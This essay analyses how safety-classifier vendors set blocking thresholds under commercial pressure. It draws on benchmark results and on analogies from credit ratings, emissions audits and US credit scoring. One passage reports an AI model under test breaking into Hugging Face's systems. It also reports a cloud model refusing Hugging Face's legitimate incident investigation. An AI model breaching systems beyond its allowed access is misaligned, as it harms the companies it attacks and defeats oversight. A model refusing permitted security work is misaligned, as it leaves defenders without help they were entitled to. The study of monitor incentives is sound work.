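| Everyone together | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Deployer whose own users are the victims | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Vendor | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Deployer whose misses mostly hurt outsiders | 1 | 4 | 20% |

If the vendor sets its default at 10%, one deployer will find it too lenient and the other too strict, and both deployers are more lenient than the public would like.

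Before applying the formula to a real classifier, a deployer has to correct its scores, because scores that are accurate on the vendor's test set can be badly wrong for the deployer's traffic. Suppose half of the test messages are harmful, but only 0.1% of the deployer's are. Each of the deployer's messages is then much less likely to be harmful than its score implies. The deployer corrects the score by multiplying the score's odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by 1/999. A score of about 0.91 then corresponds to a true probability of 1%, and a score of about 0.99 to 10%.

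*Iris Content Guard* has a default threshold of 0.5. If its scores were accurate on a test set in which half the messages were harmful, a score of 0.5 in this deployer's traffic would mean a 0.1% chance of harm. Blocking at that score makes sense only if a miss is at least 999 times as bad as a false alarm. In a product where half the messages were harmful, the same threshold would make sense if the two mistakes were equally bad. So a default can be strict for one customer and lenient for another, and the vendor often won't know which it is for a given customer.

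### Why the default becomes the policy

*Iris Content Guard* advises teams to start with a threshold of 0.5 and adjust it using a labelled sample of their own conversations. This is good advice, but labelling enough messages is expensive when harm is rare. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten harmful ones, too few to reliably tell a 5% miss rate from a 20% one. *Lost in Moderation* recommends that vendors give better guidance on setting thresholds.

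Some classifiers don't offer a useful threshold. A model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" has no built-in setting for how readily it flags requests. A deployer with access to the model's internal probabilities can set a threshold on those, but in models that reason before answering, they tend to be close to 0 or 1. In tests by Iris's developers, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly matched Iris on harmful requests at the default settings, with an F1 of 88.5 to Iris's 88.8. When the developers adjusted both models to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%.

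A vendor's choice of cut-off can also make its classifier miss harm that a different cut-off would catch. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse, in a study that a software company commissioned. The service returns a risk score and a recommended action. On 236 English test cases about gambling harm, every harmful case scored higher than every harmless one, so a suitable cut-off would have separated them without error. But the service recommended no intervention for 14.4% of the harmful cases, so a deployer that followed its recommendations would have missed them. Language models wrote the test cases, and real messages would probably be harder to separate.

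The default also includes the vendor's list of what counts as harm. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) ran three classifiers on 258 therapy conversations. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2% of the annotated material, ShieldGemma flagged 1%, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that covers financial, medical and legal advice. Meta may have had good reasons to keep a general chatbot from giving such advice, but a therapy service that adopted the default would block much of its ordinary work.

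Deployers can sometimes replace the vendor's policy with their own. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave Llama Guard 4 the rules of the social network Bluesky. The classifier then raised fewer false alarms but still did worse than the general-purpose Llama model Meta built it from. Shieldstral, which was designed to accept different policies, caught most of the harmful posts but flagged too many harmless ones.

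Better calibration would help deployers who want to apply the threshold formula. *Safety-Flag* found that all six general-purpose models in its main comparison were overconfident, and that adjusting a single number for each model reduced the error in its stated probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The correction doesn't change which messages the model considers riskier, so it can't make a poor classifier good. It also requires labelled messages, so large deployers with staff to label them are best able to adjust a threshold, while small ones are more likely to keep the vendor's.

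### Why leniency can pay

Customers notice false alarms sooner than misses. In the earlier example of a million messages, a deployer that reviewed 100 blocked messages would find about 95 false alarms. The 979,070 messages that passed included 50 misses, or about one in 19,600, so the deployer would have to read tens of thousands of messages to find a few misses.

Users add to this imbalance. They may complain or cancel a subscription when the classifier blocks a harmless question, but someone who obtains instructions for an attack has no reason to report the miss. The victim may never learn which product the attacker used, let alone which vendor supplied its classifier. Even a deployer that traces a miss to the vendor may recover little if the contract caps damages, as CrowdStrike's probably does.

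*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes how false alarms can lose a vendor business. In July 2026, an OpenAI model being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud-based language model, but the model refused the request. Switching to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model with fewer restrictions, delayed the investigation. Bianco, who works for Cisco's threat research group, advises security teams to track how often models refuse and to have a less restricted one ready. The incident involved a language model's own safeguards, not an outside vendor's classifier, but a buyer of classifiers could respond to false alarms the same way.

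Advertisers also have reason to dislike false alarms. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) notes that overly cautious filters can stop them from placing advertisements next to harmless content. This lost business is easy to count. Advertisers may also suffer if their advertisements appear beside something hateful, but only if someone notices.

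### Why strictness can pay

Misses can also be more visible than false alarms. A journalist can build a story around one chatbot that helped a teenager hurt himself, while thousands of unnecessary refusals rarely make the news. A victim's family may also sue, but hardly anyone sues over a refusal. For these rare but terrible cases, a vendor or deployer may well prefer to block too much.

This pressure is probably stronger on deployers than on vendors, because the deployer's name is on the product and reporters may not know who made the filter. But deployers can pass the pressure on by asking the vendor for a stricter classifier or choosing the strictest setting. A vendor that also runs a famous chatbot, such as OpenAI or Google, risks more of its own reputation than a startup that only sells filters.

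Tests can reward strictness too. A test that contains only harmful messages gives a perfect score to a classifier that blocks everything. Adding an equal number of harmless messages prevents this, but a vendor that maximizes accuracy on such a test will block any message that would more likely than not be harmful if half of all messages were. In traffic where 0.1% of messages are harmful, this again amounts to treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The bias may be smaller in practice, because test makers often choose harmless messages that are unusually hard to tell from harmful ones.

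Antivirus testers have dealt with a similar problem for years. AV-TEST, a German laboratory, gives products up to six points each for protection, performance and usability, and false alarms lower the usability score. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, lowers a product's award if it raises many false alarms. A vendor therefore can't come top in either laboratory's tests by flagging every file.

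Developers of safety classifiers have begun to report similar figures. *PGuard* (2026), which introduces a classifier for text and images, measures how often versions of the classifier block harmless requests from real use. On text, they blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of these requests, less than either setting of Qwen3Guard. If customers compare these figures but have no equally good ones for missed harm in real traffic, the new tests could encourage leniency as much as they correct excessive strictness.

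### Which way do current classifiers lean?

*Safety-Flag* compared models on seven sets of about 200 messages, split roughly evenly between harmful and harmless. Its most extreme results come from general-purpose models prompted to act as moderators. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless messages and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute, wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless messages but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

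Neither model is a safety classifier, and their leanings partly reflect how the researchers asked the question. The models had to choose "A" to flag a message and "B" to let it pass. When the researchers swapped the letters on a set of moral judgements, OLMo's miss rate fell from 80% to 2% and its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%, which showed that its apparent leniency was a preference for one letter.

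The test also covered four dedicated classifiers, all free to download. The cost columns below weight a false alarm at 1 and a miss at 99, as before.

| | False alarms | Misses | Cost per 1,000 messages, 0.1% harmful | Cost per 1,000 messages, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 82 | 389 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 142 | 238 |
| ShieldGemma, 9-billion-parameter version | 3.8% | 50.2% | 88 | 535 |
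| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 203 | 350 |
| No classifier | 0% | 100% | 99 | 990 |

Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma have much higher miss rates than false alarm rates, yet their errors do the least damage when 0.1% of messages are harmful. At that level, WildGuard and Aegis would raise so many false alarms that they would do more harm than having no classifier. When 1% of messages are harmful, WildGuard is clearly the best of the four. The harmless messages in these tests are harder to classify than most real ones, so the damage in actual use should be lower. WildGuard and Aegis had also trained on data related to some of the test sets. A miss rate several times the false alarm rate can be the right choice when harm is rare, so it isn't by itself evidence that a vendor has been too lenient.

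Wu and colleagues also found that some of their 18 downloadable models leaned toward blocking too much and others toward missing harm. Llama Guard 2 and both sizes of ShieldGemma had many more false alarms than misses. At least six others, including WildGuard, NemotronGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard 4, had more misses than false alarms. The larger PolyGuard was nearly even on prompts, with 9.6% misses and 9.1% false alarms.

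These results are hard to explain by the makers' incentives alone. Llama Guard 2 errs in the opposite direction from versions 1 and 4. Meta made all three, and its reasons to fear a scandal or a loss of users probably didn't reverse between releases. The larger ShieldGemma flagged too much in Wu and colleagues' test but missed half of the harm in *Safety-Flag*, which has a broader set of messages. Many of those misses occurred because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm. Whether a classifier appears to miss harm or block too much therefore depends partly on the test.

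Kang and colleagues compared 19 systems, most of them downloadable. The commercial ones included two OpenAI moderation models and the filters from Azure and Amazon. On social media rules, the systems had an average precision of 0.70, meaning that about 70% of what they flagged was harmful. Their average recall was 0.48, so they missed 52% of the harmful examples. Because the test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, a single classifier with these averages would wrongly flag about 20% of the harmless ones.

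The commercial services missed more harmful content than the average filter. On rules for messaging platforms, Amazon's filter caught 28% of the harmful examples, OpenAI's newer model 15% and Azure's filter 13%, while WildGuard caught 85%. Kang and colleagues describe the general pattern as a bias toward avoiding false alarms. Narrow coverage explains part of this pattern. On rules drawn from Instagram's policies, the average F1 was 0.72 for hate speech but only 0.27 for people misrepresenting their identity, which many filters were never meant to detect.

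Tuteliq Detect, also a commercial product, leaned toward misses: it missed 11.4% of Tuzhykov's harmful English cases and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, if 1,000 of a million messages were harmful, it would miss 114 and wrongly flag about 13,000. Using the earlier costs, the misses would cost about 11,300 and the false alarms about 13,000. The lean toward misses therefore looks much smaller when the calculation accounts for how rare harm is.

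The few commercial services in these tests mostly err toward missing harm. Customers' dislike of false alarms could explain this, but so could narrow policies, old training data or a sensible response to harm being rare. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to see how a vendor's settings changed when its incentives changed, and nobody seems to have published such a study for safety classifiers.

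### What happens when the firm under inspection pays

Researchers have studied incentives in other markets where a company sells judgements and someone else suffers if those judgements are too lenient, such as credit ratings. Bond issuers pay agencies to rate their risk of default, and investors use the ratings for free. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that ratings quality "has surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades.

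Moody's and S&P dominated the credit rating business for decades, and many policymakers hoped that more competition would improve it. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the expansion of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from under 10% in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare industries while controlling for market-wide trends.

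Where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also predicted defaults less well. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated safe enough to be "investment grade", compared with 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

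Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that competition reduced the future profits an agency could earn from a good reputation, so protecting that reputation became less worthwhile. Investors also learn slowly whether a rating was accurate, because many bonds take 10 or 20 years to mature. Becker and Milbourn thought it less likely that Fitch had grown fastest where defaults were hard to predict, because figures from companies' accounts predicted defaults equally well in those industries. They also thought it less likely that issuers had shopped around for the best rating, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid.

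*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's growth and found no relation between its market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The two studies' findings conflict on whether a third competitor made ratings more generous, so Fitch's example alone isn't enough to justify limiting the number of vendors.

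Vehicle inspections offer evidence from many more sellers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed vehicles more often and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Drivers want to pass, and the extra pollution falls mostly on other people. The findings are correlational, but the risk of losing customers is a plausible reason for the leniency.

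Deployers differ somewhat from drivers who want a certificate, because most deployers want to catch at least some harm. The comparison is closest when a deployer has a filter mainly to satisfy an auditor or a large customer. That deployer gains little from what the filter catches, so it would prefer one that rarely interferes.

The strongest evidence that incentives can change inspectors' judgements comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). 3ie, which helped fund the research, says 233 plants were in the new system.

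Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements. When independent engineers checked the same sites, they found that 29% of the audit readings falsely put pollution below the legal limit. The regulator could already ban dishonest auditors, and firms could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but neither rule had prevented the false readings.

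In the experiment, researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning the plants. From the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

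Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But all the changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of changing who paid the auditors from that of the checks or the higher pay. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence, though, that paying for accuracy itself helped.

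Changing who pays may matter less for safety classifiers. Auditors in Gujarat could take an honest reading if they wanted to, whereas a classifier may miss a harmful message because its makers don't know how to detect it. Better incentives would lead vendors to change the threshold immediately, but improving accuracy takes research. The random checks would be easier to copy. Someone could send unannounced harmful test messages through a vendor's service and publish how many it missed, without changing who buys the classifier.

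### When do more vendors make classifiers more lenient?

The threshold formula helps explain why competition can have opposite effects. Suppose a new rival doubles what a vendor loses from each mistake that its customers notice. If they notice only false alarms, the vendor's loss from a false alarm rises from 1 to 2 while its loss from a miss stays at 9, so its best threshold rises from 10% to 18%. If they notice misses equally well, the losses become 2 and 18, and the threshold stays at 10%. If reliable public tests then doubled the loss from a miss again, to 36, the threshold would fall to about 5%.

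Competition also gives vendors a reason to build more accurate classifiers, so a more lenient threshold doesn't always lead to more misses. A better classifier with a threshold of 18% could let less harm through than a poor one at 10%. But where customers see only false alarms, vendors will tend to use the added accuracy to reduce those.

Becker and Milbourn point to markets where competition seems to have helped. When S&P began rating insurers in competition with the established agency, A.M. Best, the content of the ratings improved. Competition also had good effects among stock analysts. Investors pay indirectly for analysts' advice and can check many of the predictions within months. A buyer who suffers from bad advice and soon finds out has a reason to switch and the information to do so.

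For safety classifiers, these conditions depend on the kind of harm. On a social network, people who receive abuse can report it within minutes and may leave if it continues. The deployer loses users and can measure the misses from the reports, so more choice of vendors should help it get a stricter or better filter. A bank that has to refund customers after a scam is in a similar position.

With cyberattacks and biological weapons, by contrast, the victims are usually strangers to the deployer. The deployer may never learn that its product helped, but it will hear from the security researchers and biologists whose legitimate questions its classifier blocks. Adding vendors could then make every classifier more lenient on the kinds of harm where a single miss does the most damage. Buying from different vendors could also help less, even if their errors were otherwise unrelated, because they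 would all have the same reason to raise the threshold for blocking.

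## What does credit scoring show about a market with one dominant score?

US mortgage lending has relied on one credit score for decades, but it has diversified in two ways. Lenders have long had to collect data from three companies, and since September 2026 they have been able to choose between two formulas. The extra data protects borrowers against some errors. The choice of formula may help people for whom the old score was inaccurate, but it lets lenders pick the more generous result.

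### Files, formulas and cut-offs

Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on most American adults. The files record what people have borrowed and whether they paid on time, mostly based on reports from their lenders. FICO and VantageScore supply formulas that turn a file into a score, usually between 300 and 850, with higher scores for people who seem more likely to repay. Each lender then decides what score it requires and what interest to charge.

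The three credit bureaus' files on a person often differ, so the same formula can give three different scores. The bureaus created VantageScore together, so it is not fully independent of them.

A lender's cut-off works like a safety classifier's threshold. Refusing someone who would have repaid is a false alarm, and lending to someone who defaults is a miss.

### Why one score became standard

Many mortgage lenders sell their loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bundle them into securities and guarantee the payments to investors. For decades, both companies' rules called for an old version of the FICO score, now known as Classic FICO. A lender that preferred another formula would have had trouble selling its loans.

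Investors also had reasons to want one score. They can't examine thousands of borrowers, but they can compare two bundles of loans if the same formula scored everyone. They can also use past loans to estimate how many borrowers at each score will default. A new formula has no such record. Nunes (2026), in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*, reports that the two companies published historical scores covering about 2013 to 2025 so that others could test VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, a newer FICO formula.

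Switching is also expensive, because a lender has to change its software, contracts and cut-offs, and the companies that buy its loans have to accept the new score. *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026) cites a 44-year veteran of the industry who expects VantageScore to take a long time to become standard.

A shared score let small lenders judge applicants without employing statisticians, and it let borrowers compare offers based on the same number. But it also gave FICO power over prices. Bill Pulte, director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, claims that FICO has raised its price by 1,800% since 2020. FICO now charges mortgage lenders in its preferred programme a wholesale price of $10 per score, according to Bolivar (2026), *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*.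 If Pulte's figure refers to that price, a score cost about 53 cents in 2020.

### The Equifax error of 2022

On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. Some inputs to the scores depend on dates, such as whether a person has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. After the change, the server wrongly calculated these inputs from a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025).

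Equifax then ran formulas, including FICO's, on the wrong inputs. It also sold some of those inputs, so scores that other companies calculated from them may have been wrong too. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" on a live server. The error lasted until April 8, although Equifax (2022) originally said it ended on April 6.

Several counts of the people affected are in circulation, and they measure different things:

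| Source | What it counts | People |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Score fell by 25 points or more | 139,000 |
| Equifax | Score moved by 25 points or more | fewer than 300,000 |
| CFPB | Score fell by 10 points or more | more than 600,000 |
| Lawyers for the people affected | Equifax reported a wrong score or input to a third party | about 4 million |

If Equifax's count includes rises as well as falls, up to about 160,000 people may have had scores at least 25 points too high. They had no reason to complain, and their lenders may have unknowingly taken on extra risk.

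The error reached many lenders at once because their scores all came from the same source. Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Error* (2022), a notice to lenders, warned that the error might have affected about 12% of the scores based on Equifax data in those weeks. Any lender that had received the data online could be affected, even if it had bought the data through another company. The notice also reminded lenders that they were responsible for correcting the data behind the loans they sold to Fannie Mae.

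A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2022) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that 18% of applicants at one big bank had wrong scores, with an average error of eight points. Equifax reportedly began telling lenders in May, weeks after it had fixed the error. It issued a public statement on August 2, four and a half months after the faulty change.

Lenders that bought scores from all three bureaus might have been able to detect the problem sooner. If all the wrong scores at that bank were too low, the average Equifax score fell by about 1.4 points (18% of eight points) relative to the other bureaus' scores for the same people. Nobody would notice a shift that small in one applicant's scores. But if the gap between two bureaus' scores normally has a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap over 10,000 applicants has a standard error of only 0.2 points, so a 1.4-point shift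 would stand out. Deployers with two safety classifiers can watch for a similar sudden change in how often the classifiers disagree.

### What the error cost Equifax

Equifax argued in 2022 that most scores hadn't changed and that a changed score doesn't always change a lender's decision. This is true. A fall from 800 to 775 may make no difference, but a fall from 681 to 679 can lead to a refusal. The CFPB estimated that thousands of people may have been offered worse terms.

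Equifax agreed to the CFPB's order in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings about the error. The CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* gives the penalty as $15 million, which also covers failures in how Equifax handled disputes. That month, Equifax also settled with New York's attorney general over 76,000 residents whose scores had fallen. According to Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025), Equifax also agreed to update its controls on system changes.

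The largest cost came from a class action. In the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Equifax agreed to pay $100 million while denying that it had broken the law. AJC's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026) reports that the settlement covers around 4 million people, or about $25 each before legal fees. Only people who file a valid claim will be paid, so each could receive more. A federal court granted preliminary approval on August 17, 2026, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026).

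The people in this case could sue even though most of them had never chosen Equifax. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, and it gives rights to the people in the files as well as to the lenders who pay. CrowdStrike's dispute with Delta is largely about a contract between a vendor and its customer. If a safety classifier blocks a user's harmless message, the user usually has no contract with the vendor and would probably struggle to bring a similar claim.

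### Refused everywhere

When lenders buy the same score, an error in it can affect a person's applications to all of them. Suppose someone should have a score of 700, but an error lowers it to 670. Ten lenders with a cut-off of 680 will all refuse, and the refusals after the first add no information about the borrower. This is the outcome homogenization that Bommasani and colleagues measured in machine-learning systems. Different cut-offs give some protection even when the score is shared. If they range from 640 to 720, some lenders will still accept the person, though probably at a higher interest rate.

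People can ask a credit bureau to correct their file, but this doesn't always work. Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month. The CFPB found that in the vast majority of them, Equifax accepted the answer of the company that had supplied the disputed information, without any review. Deleted entries could also return, for example after a debt was sold to a new collector. Every lender that used a faulty file could therefore keep misjudging the person, even after that person had reported the mistake.

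Whether a second score would help depends on where the error is. In March 2022, Equifax made another coding mistake, which duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files, so the files themselves were wrong. Equifax says the larger error affected only the calculations based on its files. The table compares two remedies for these and other problems.

| Problem | A second formula at the same bureau | The same formula at a second bureau |
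|---|---|---|
| The formula weighs the evidence badly | Can help | Doesn't help |
| The bureau calculates the inputs wrongly | Helps only if the formula doesn't use those inputs | Can help |
| One bureau's file is wrong | Rarely helps | Can help |
| A lender reports the same mistake to all three bureaus | Rarely helps | Doesn't help |
| The person has little credit history | May give a score where the first can't, with little to base it on | Helps only if that bureau has more records |

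The last problem, often called a thin file, is hard to solve by adding more scorers. Someone who has paid rent on time for years may have no record of it at any bureau. A better formula can extract more information from a short history, but it can't use payments that nobody reported.

A shared mistake can also survive in all three files because the bureaus share a dispute system as well as sources. They send most disputes through e-OSCAR, which Equifax owns jointly with other credit bureaus. The system passes on a short code for each complaint and returns a two-digit answer, so the company that made the mistake may never see details that the code leaves out. Safety classifiers that share wrongly labelled training data have a similar problem.

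### Three bureaus or two?

Using all three bureaus for a mortgage is called a tri-merge. It is close to a rule requiring diversity within a deployment, since one lender gets three assessments of the same person. For a single borrower, the lender normally uses the middle score. This protects against a mistake at any one bureau, because the middle score always stays within the range of the other two bureaus' scores.

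Suppose a borrower's scores are 690 at Experian, 700 at TransUnion and 710 at Equifax, and an error then lowers the Equifax score by 40 points.

| Score the lender uses | Before the error | After the error |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax alone | 710 | 670 |
| Lower of Equifax and TransUnion | 700 | 670 |
| Average of Equifax and TransUnion | 705 | 685 |
| Middle of all three | 700 | 690 |

With a cut-off of 680, a lender would refuse the borrower under the first two rules and accept them under the others. A lender can detect an error by comparing scores from two bureaus, but needs a third score to identify the outlier. This protection fails if two of the files contain the same mistake.

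The main objection is the price. Brokers reported in January 2026 that pulling all three credit reports cost more than $200. If a lender pays FICO $10 per report, the scores account for only $30 of that, so a cheaper scoring formula would save much less than dropping a bureau.

The Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents lenders, wants FHFA to require only one score for borrowers who score 700 or higher. Most of these borrowers would probably qualify whichever bureau the lender used. But if one bureau mistakenly gave a 715 to someone whose scores should all be 690, the lender would have no reason to buy the other reports that would reveal the error.

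The bureaus' trade group, the Consumer Data Industry Association, calls the tri-merge "critical to the safety and soundness of the mortgage industry". Its members would lose sales if lenders bought fewer reports, but the example above suggests its argument has some merit. Whalen (2026), in *Pulte's VantageScore push misses the real fix*, argues that letting lenders choose how many reports to buy would force the bureaus to clean up their data. That would work if lenders rewarded accuracy, but a lender that plans to sell the loan may prefer whichever bureau gives the borrower the highest score.

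A compromise would be to require two reports, known as a bi-merge. *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports Bank of America Securities' view that using two bureaus raises borrowers' scores under either formula. The effect's size would depend on how lenders combine the scores and who chooses the bureaus. If a borrower has scores of 660, 680 and 720, the middle score is 680. A lender that picks the best two and averages them gets 700. If it has to use the lower of those two, it gets 680, and if the pair is chosen at random, the lower score would often be 660.

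FHFA could stop lenders from picking the best pair by assigning two bureaus at random to each application, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories. Borrowers would still lose the protection of the third score. In early October, *FHFA's Pulte expected to announce move to bi-merge credit checks* (Sexton, 2026) reported that an announcement was likely at the Mortgage Bankers Association's convention. Pulte cancelled his in-person appearance, and the change was still under consideration in late October.

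### FICO or VantageScore, whichever is higher

FHFA has moved faster on formulas. In April 2026, Pulte directed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to add VantageScore and FICO 10T to their rules. A pilot with 50 lenders began on May 1. During the pilot, lenders used VantageScore 4.0 for more than 9% of the mortgages that the two companies turned into securities. On September 4, FHFA let every lender that sells mortgages to the two companies use the score.

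Use of VantageScore then grew quickly. Fannie Mae reported that 37% of the conventional applications created in its underwriting system in September included a VantageScore. An application can also include a FICO score, and the lender may use that one instead, so the 37% isn't a market share. Adoption of FICO 10T is behind that of VantageScore. *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that FICO 10T was heading for adoption in 2027 at the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, but was still pending at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

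The two formulas can give the same person very different scores. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Someone whose FICO score is too low can now get a better price on a loan, or perhaps a loan that no lender would have made before. But we can't tell from one example, chosen by a lender that benefits from the change, how common such gaps are or which score is right.

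Until October, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before working out the fee that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac charges for a riskier loan, so a borrower with 708 would have counted as 688. Both companies now use the same fee table for VantageScore and FICO, and that borrower counts as 708. If people with a VantageScore of 708 default more often than people with a FICO score of 708, they now pay too little. But the flat 20-point deduction could have been too large for some borrowers and too small for others.

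The worry is that lenders will calculate both scores and use the higher one. Lenders that sell their loans have an incentive to do this because a higher score makes the loan cheaper for the customer, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bear most of the loss if the customer defaults. Bond issuers have a similar incentive to shop among credit rating agencies.

Even two equally good scores become too generous when lenders always choose the higher one. Suppose each is right on average but has a random error with standard deviation *σ*, and the correlation between the errors is *ρ*. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the higher score exceeds the true one on average by:

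*σ*√((1 − *ρ*)/π)

With *σ* at 20 points, this is about 11 points if the errors are independent, 8 if their correlation is 0.5, and zero if they are identical. The more the two formulas differ, the more choosing between them inflates the result. Averaging the two scores would instead reduce the error's standard deviation from 20 points to 14 if the errors are independent and to 17 if their correlation is 0.5.

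Requiring lenders to consider both scores can therefore have the opposite effect from letting them use either. FHFA has limited one form of picking by requiring a lender that chooses VantageScore to get it from all three bureaus. When Pennymac, a large lender, buys a loan that uses VantageScore from a smaller lender, it requires both scores from all three bureaus for every borrower. Lenders can still use the higher score, but this requirement leaves a record of the difference between the two.

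Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could raise their fees to offset the inflation, but borrowers whose two scores agree would then pay more without gaining from the choice of score. Rocket Mortgage, which is making VantageScore its preferred score for eligible loans to its direct customers, reports an average saving of $1,600 at closing among borrowers who saved money. That figure doesn't measure how much the typical borrower gained, and it doesn't show who will bear the cost of any extra defaults.

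Researchers will eventually be able to check some of this by comparing default rates among borrowers with the same FICO score but different VantageScores. A single dominant score makes this harder, because people whom every lender refuses never get the chance to repay. If some of them get a mortgage because of a second score, researchers can use their payment records to check whether the first score overstated their risk. Deployers of safety classifiers can get similar evidence by having a person review blocked messages, without letting them through.

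## Would a rule requiring diversity reduce the risk?

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) proposed a rule like this when nearly every personal computer ran Microsoft Windows. The rule would have barred any operating system from running on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry. No government appears to have adopted the limit, and one of the seven researchers later found serious flaws in the argument for it.

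### The argument over Windows

Geer and colleagues were mainly worried about worms, programs that take over one computer and use it to attack the next. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the US in 2002, so a worm written for Windows could usually run on the next computer it reached. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but a worm can take them over too if they run the same software. Software fixes helped less than they should have because many owners never installed them. The Slammer worm, for example, used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier.

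Along with their limit, Geer and colleagues demanded that Microsoft publish the technical details other companies needed to make compatible products. Otherwise, customers who left Windows would lose programs and documents they depended on. The trade group that published the paper had long warned about Microsoft's dominance, though it said Geer and colleagues had reached their conclusions independently. The consultancy Gartner also advised companies to use other systems in some areas, according to RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003).

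Many of the replies were about cost. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), a printed debate, Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft pointed out that airlines standardize their fleets to save money on buying, running and maintaining planes, rather than flying as many types as possible in case a design defect grounds one. Bradner (2004) accepted that an organization with ten unrelated operating systems would have only about 10% of its computers at risk from any one flaw, but doubted that anyone could find more than three. Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes an analyst who expected attackers to target the alternatives once they became popular.

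Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, revisited the subject in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He now thought that computers with the same operating system differed more than the original argument assumed, for example in their firewalls and settings. This was one reason the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of its more than a billion possible victims. Running two systems also takes more money and expertise, and one system secured by experts may be safer than two maintained by less skilled staff. Finally, he argued that two systems are little better than one, and that a second system gives attackers more possible ways in, when they need only one.

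These points apply only partly to safety classifiers. Deployers that share a classifier still use different language models, policies and thresholds, so a shared miss won't always do the same damage. The claim that "two is little better than one" is also too pessimistic for outages and bad updates. In the earlier example of 100 deployers, where harm grew with the square of the number hit, average harm was 200 units a year with one vendor and 53 with four independent vendors. With two it would be 102, so adding a second vendor achieves two-thirds of the reduction that comes from having four.

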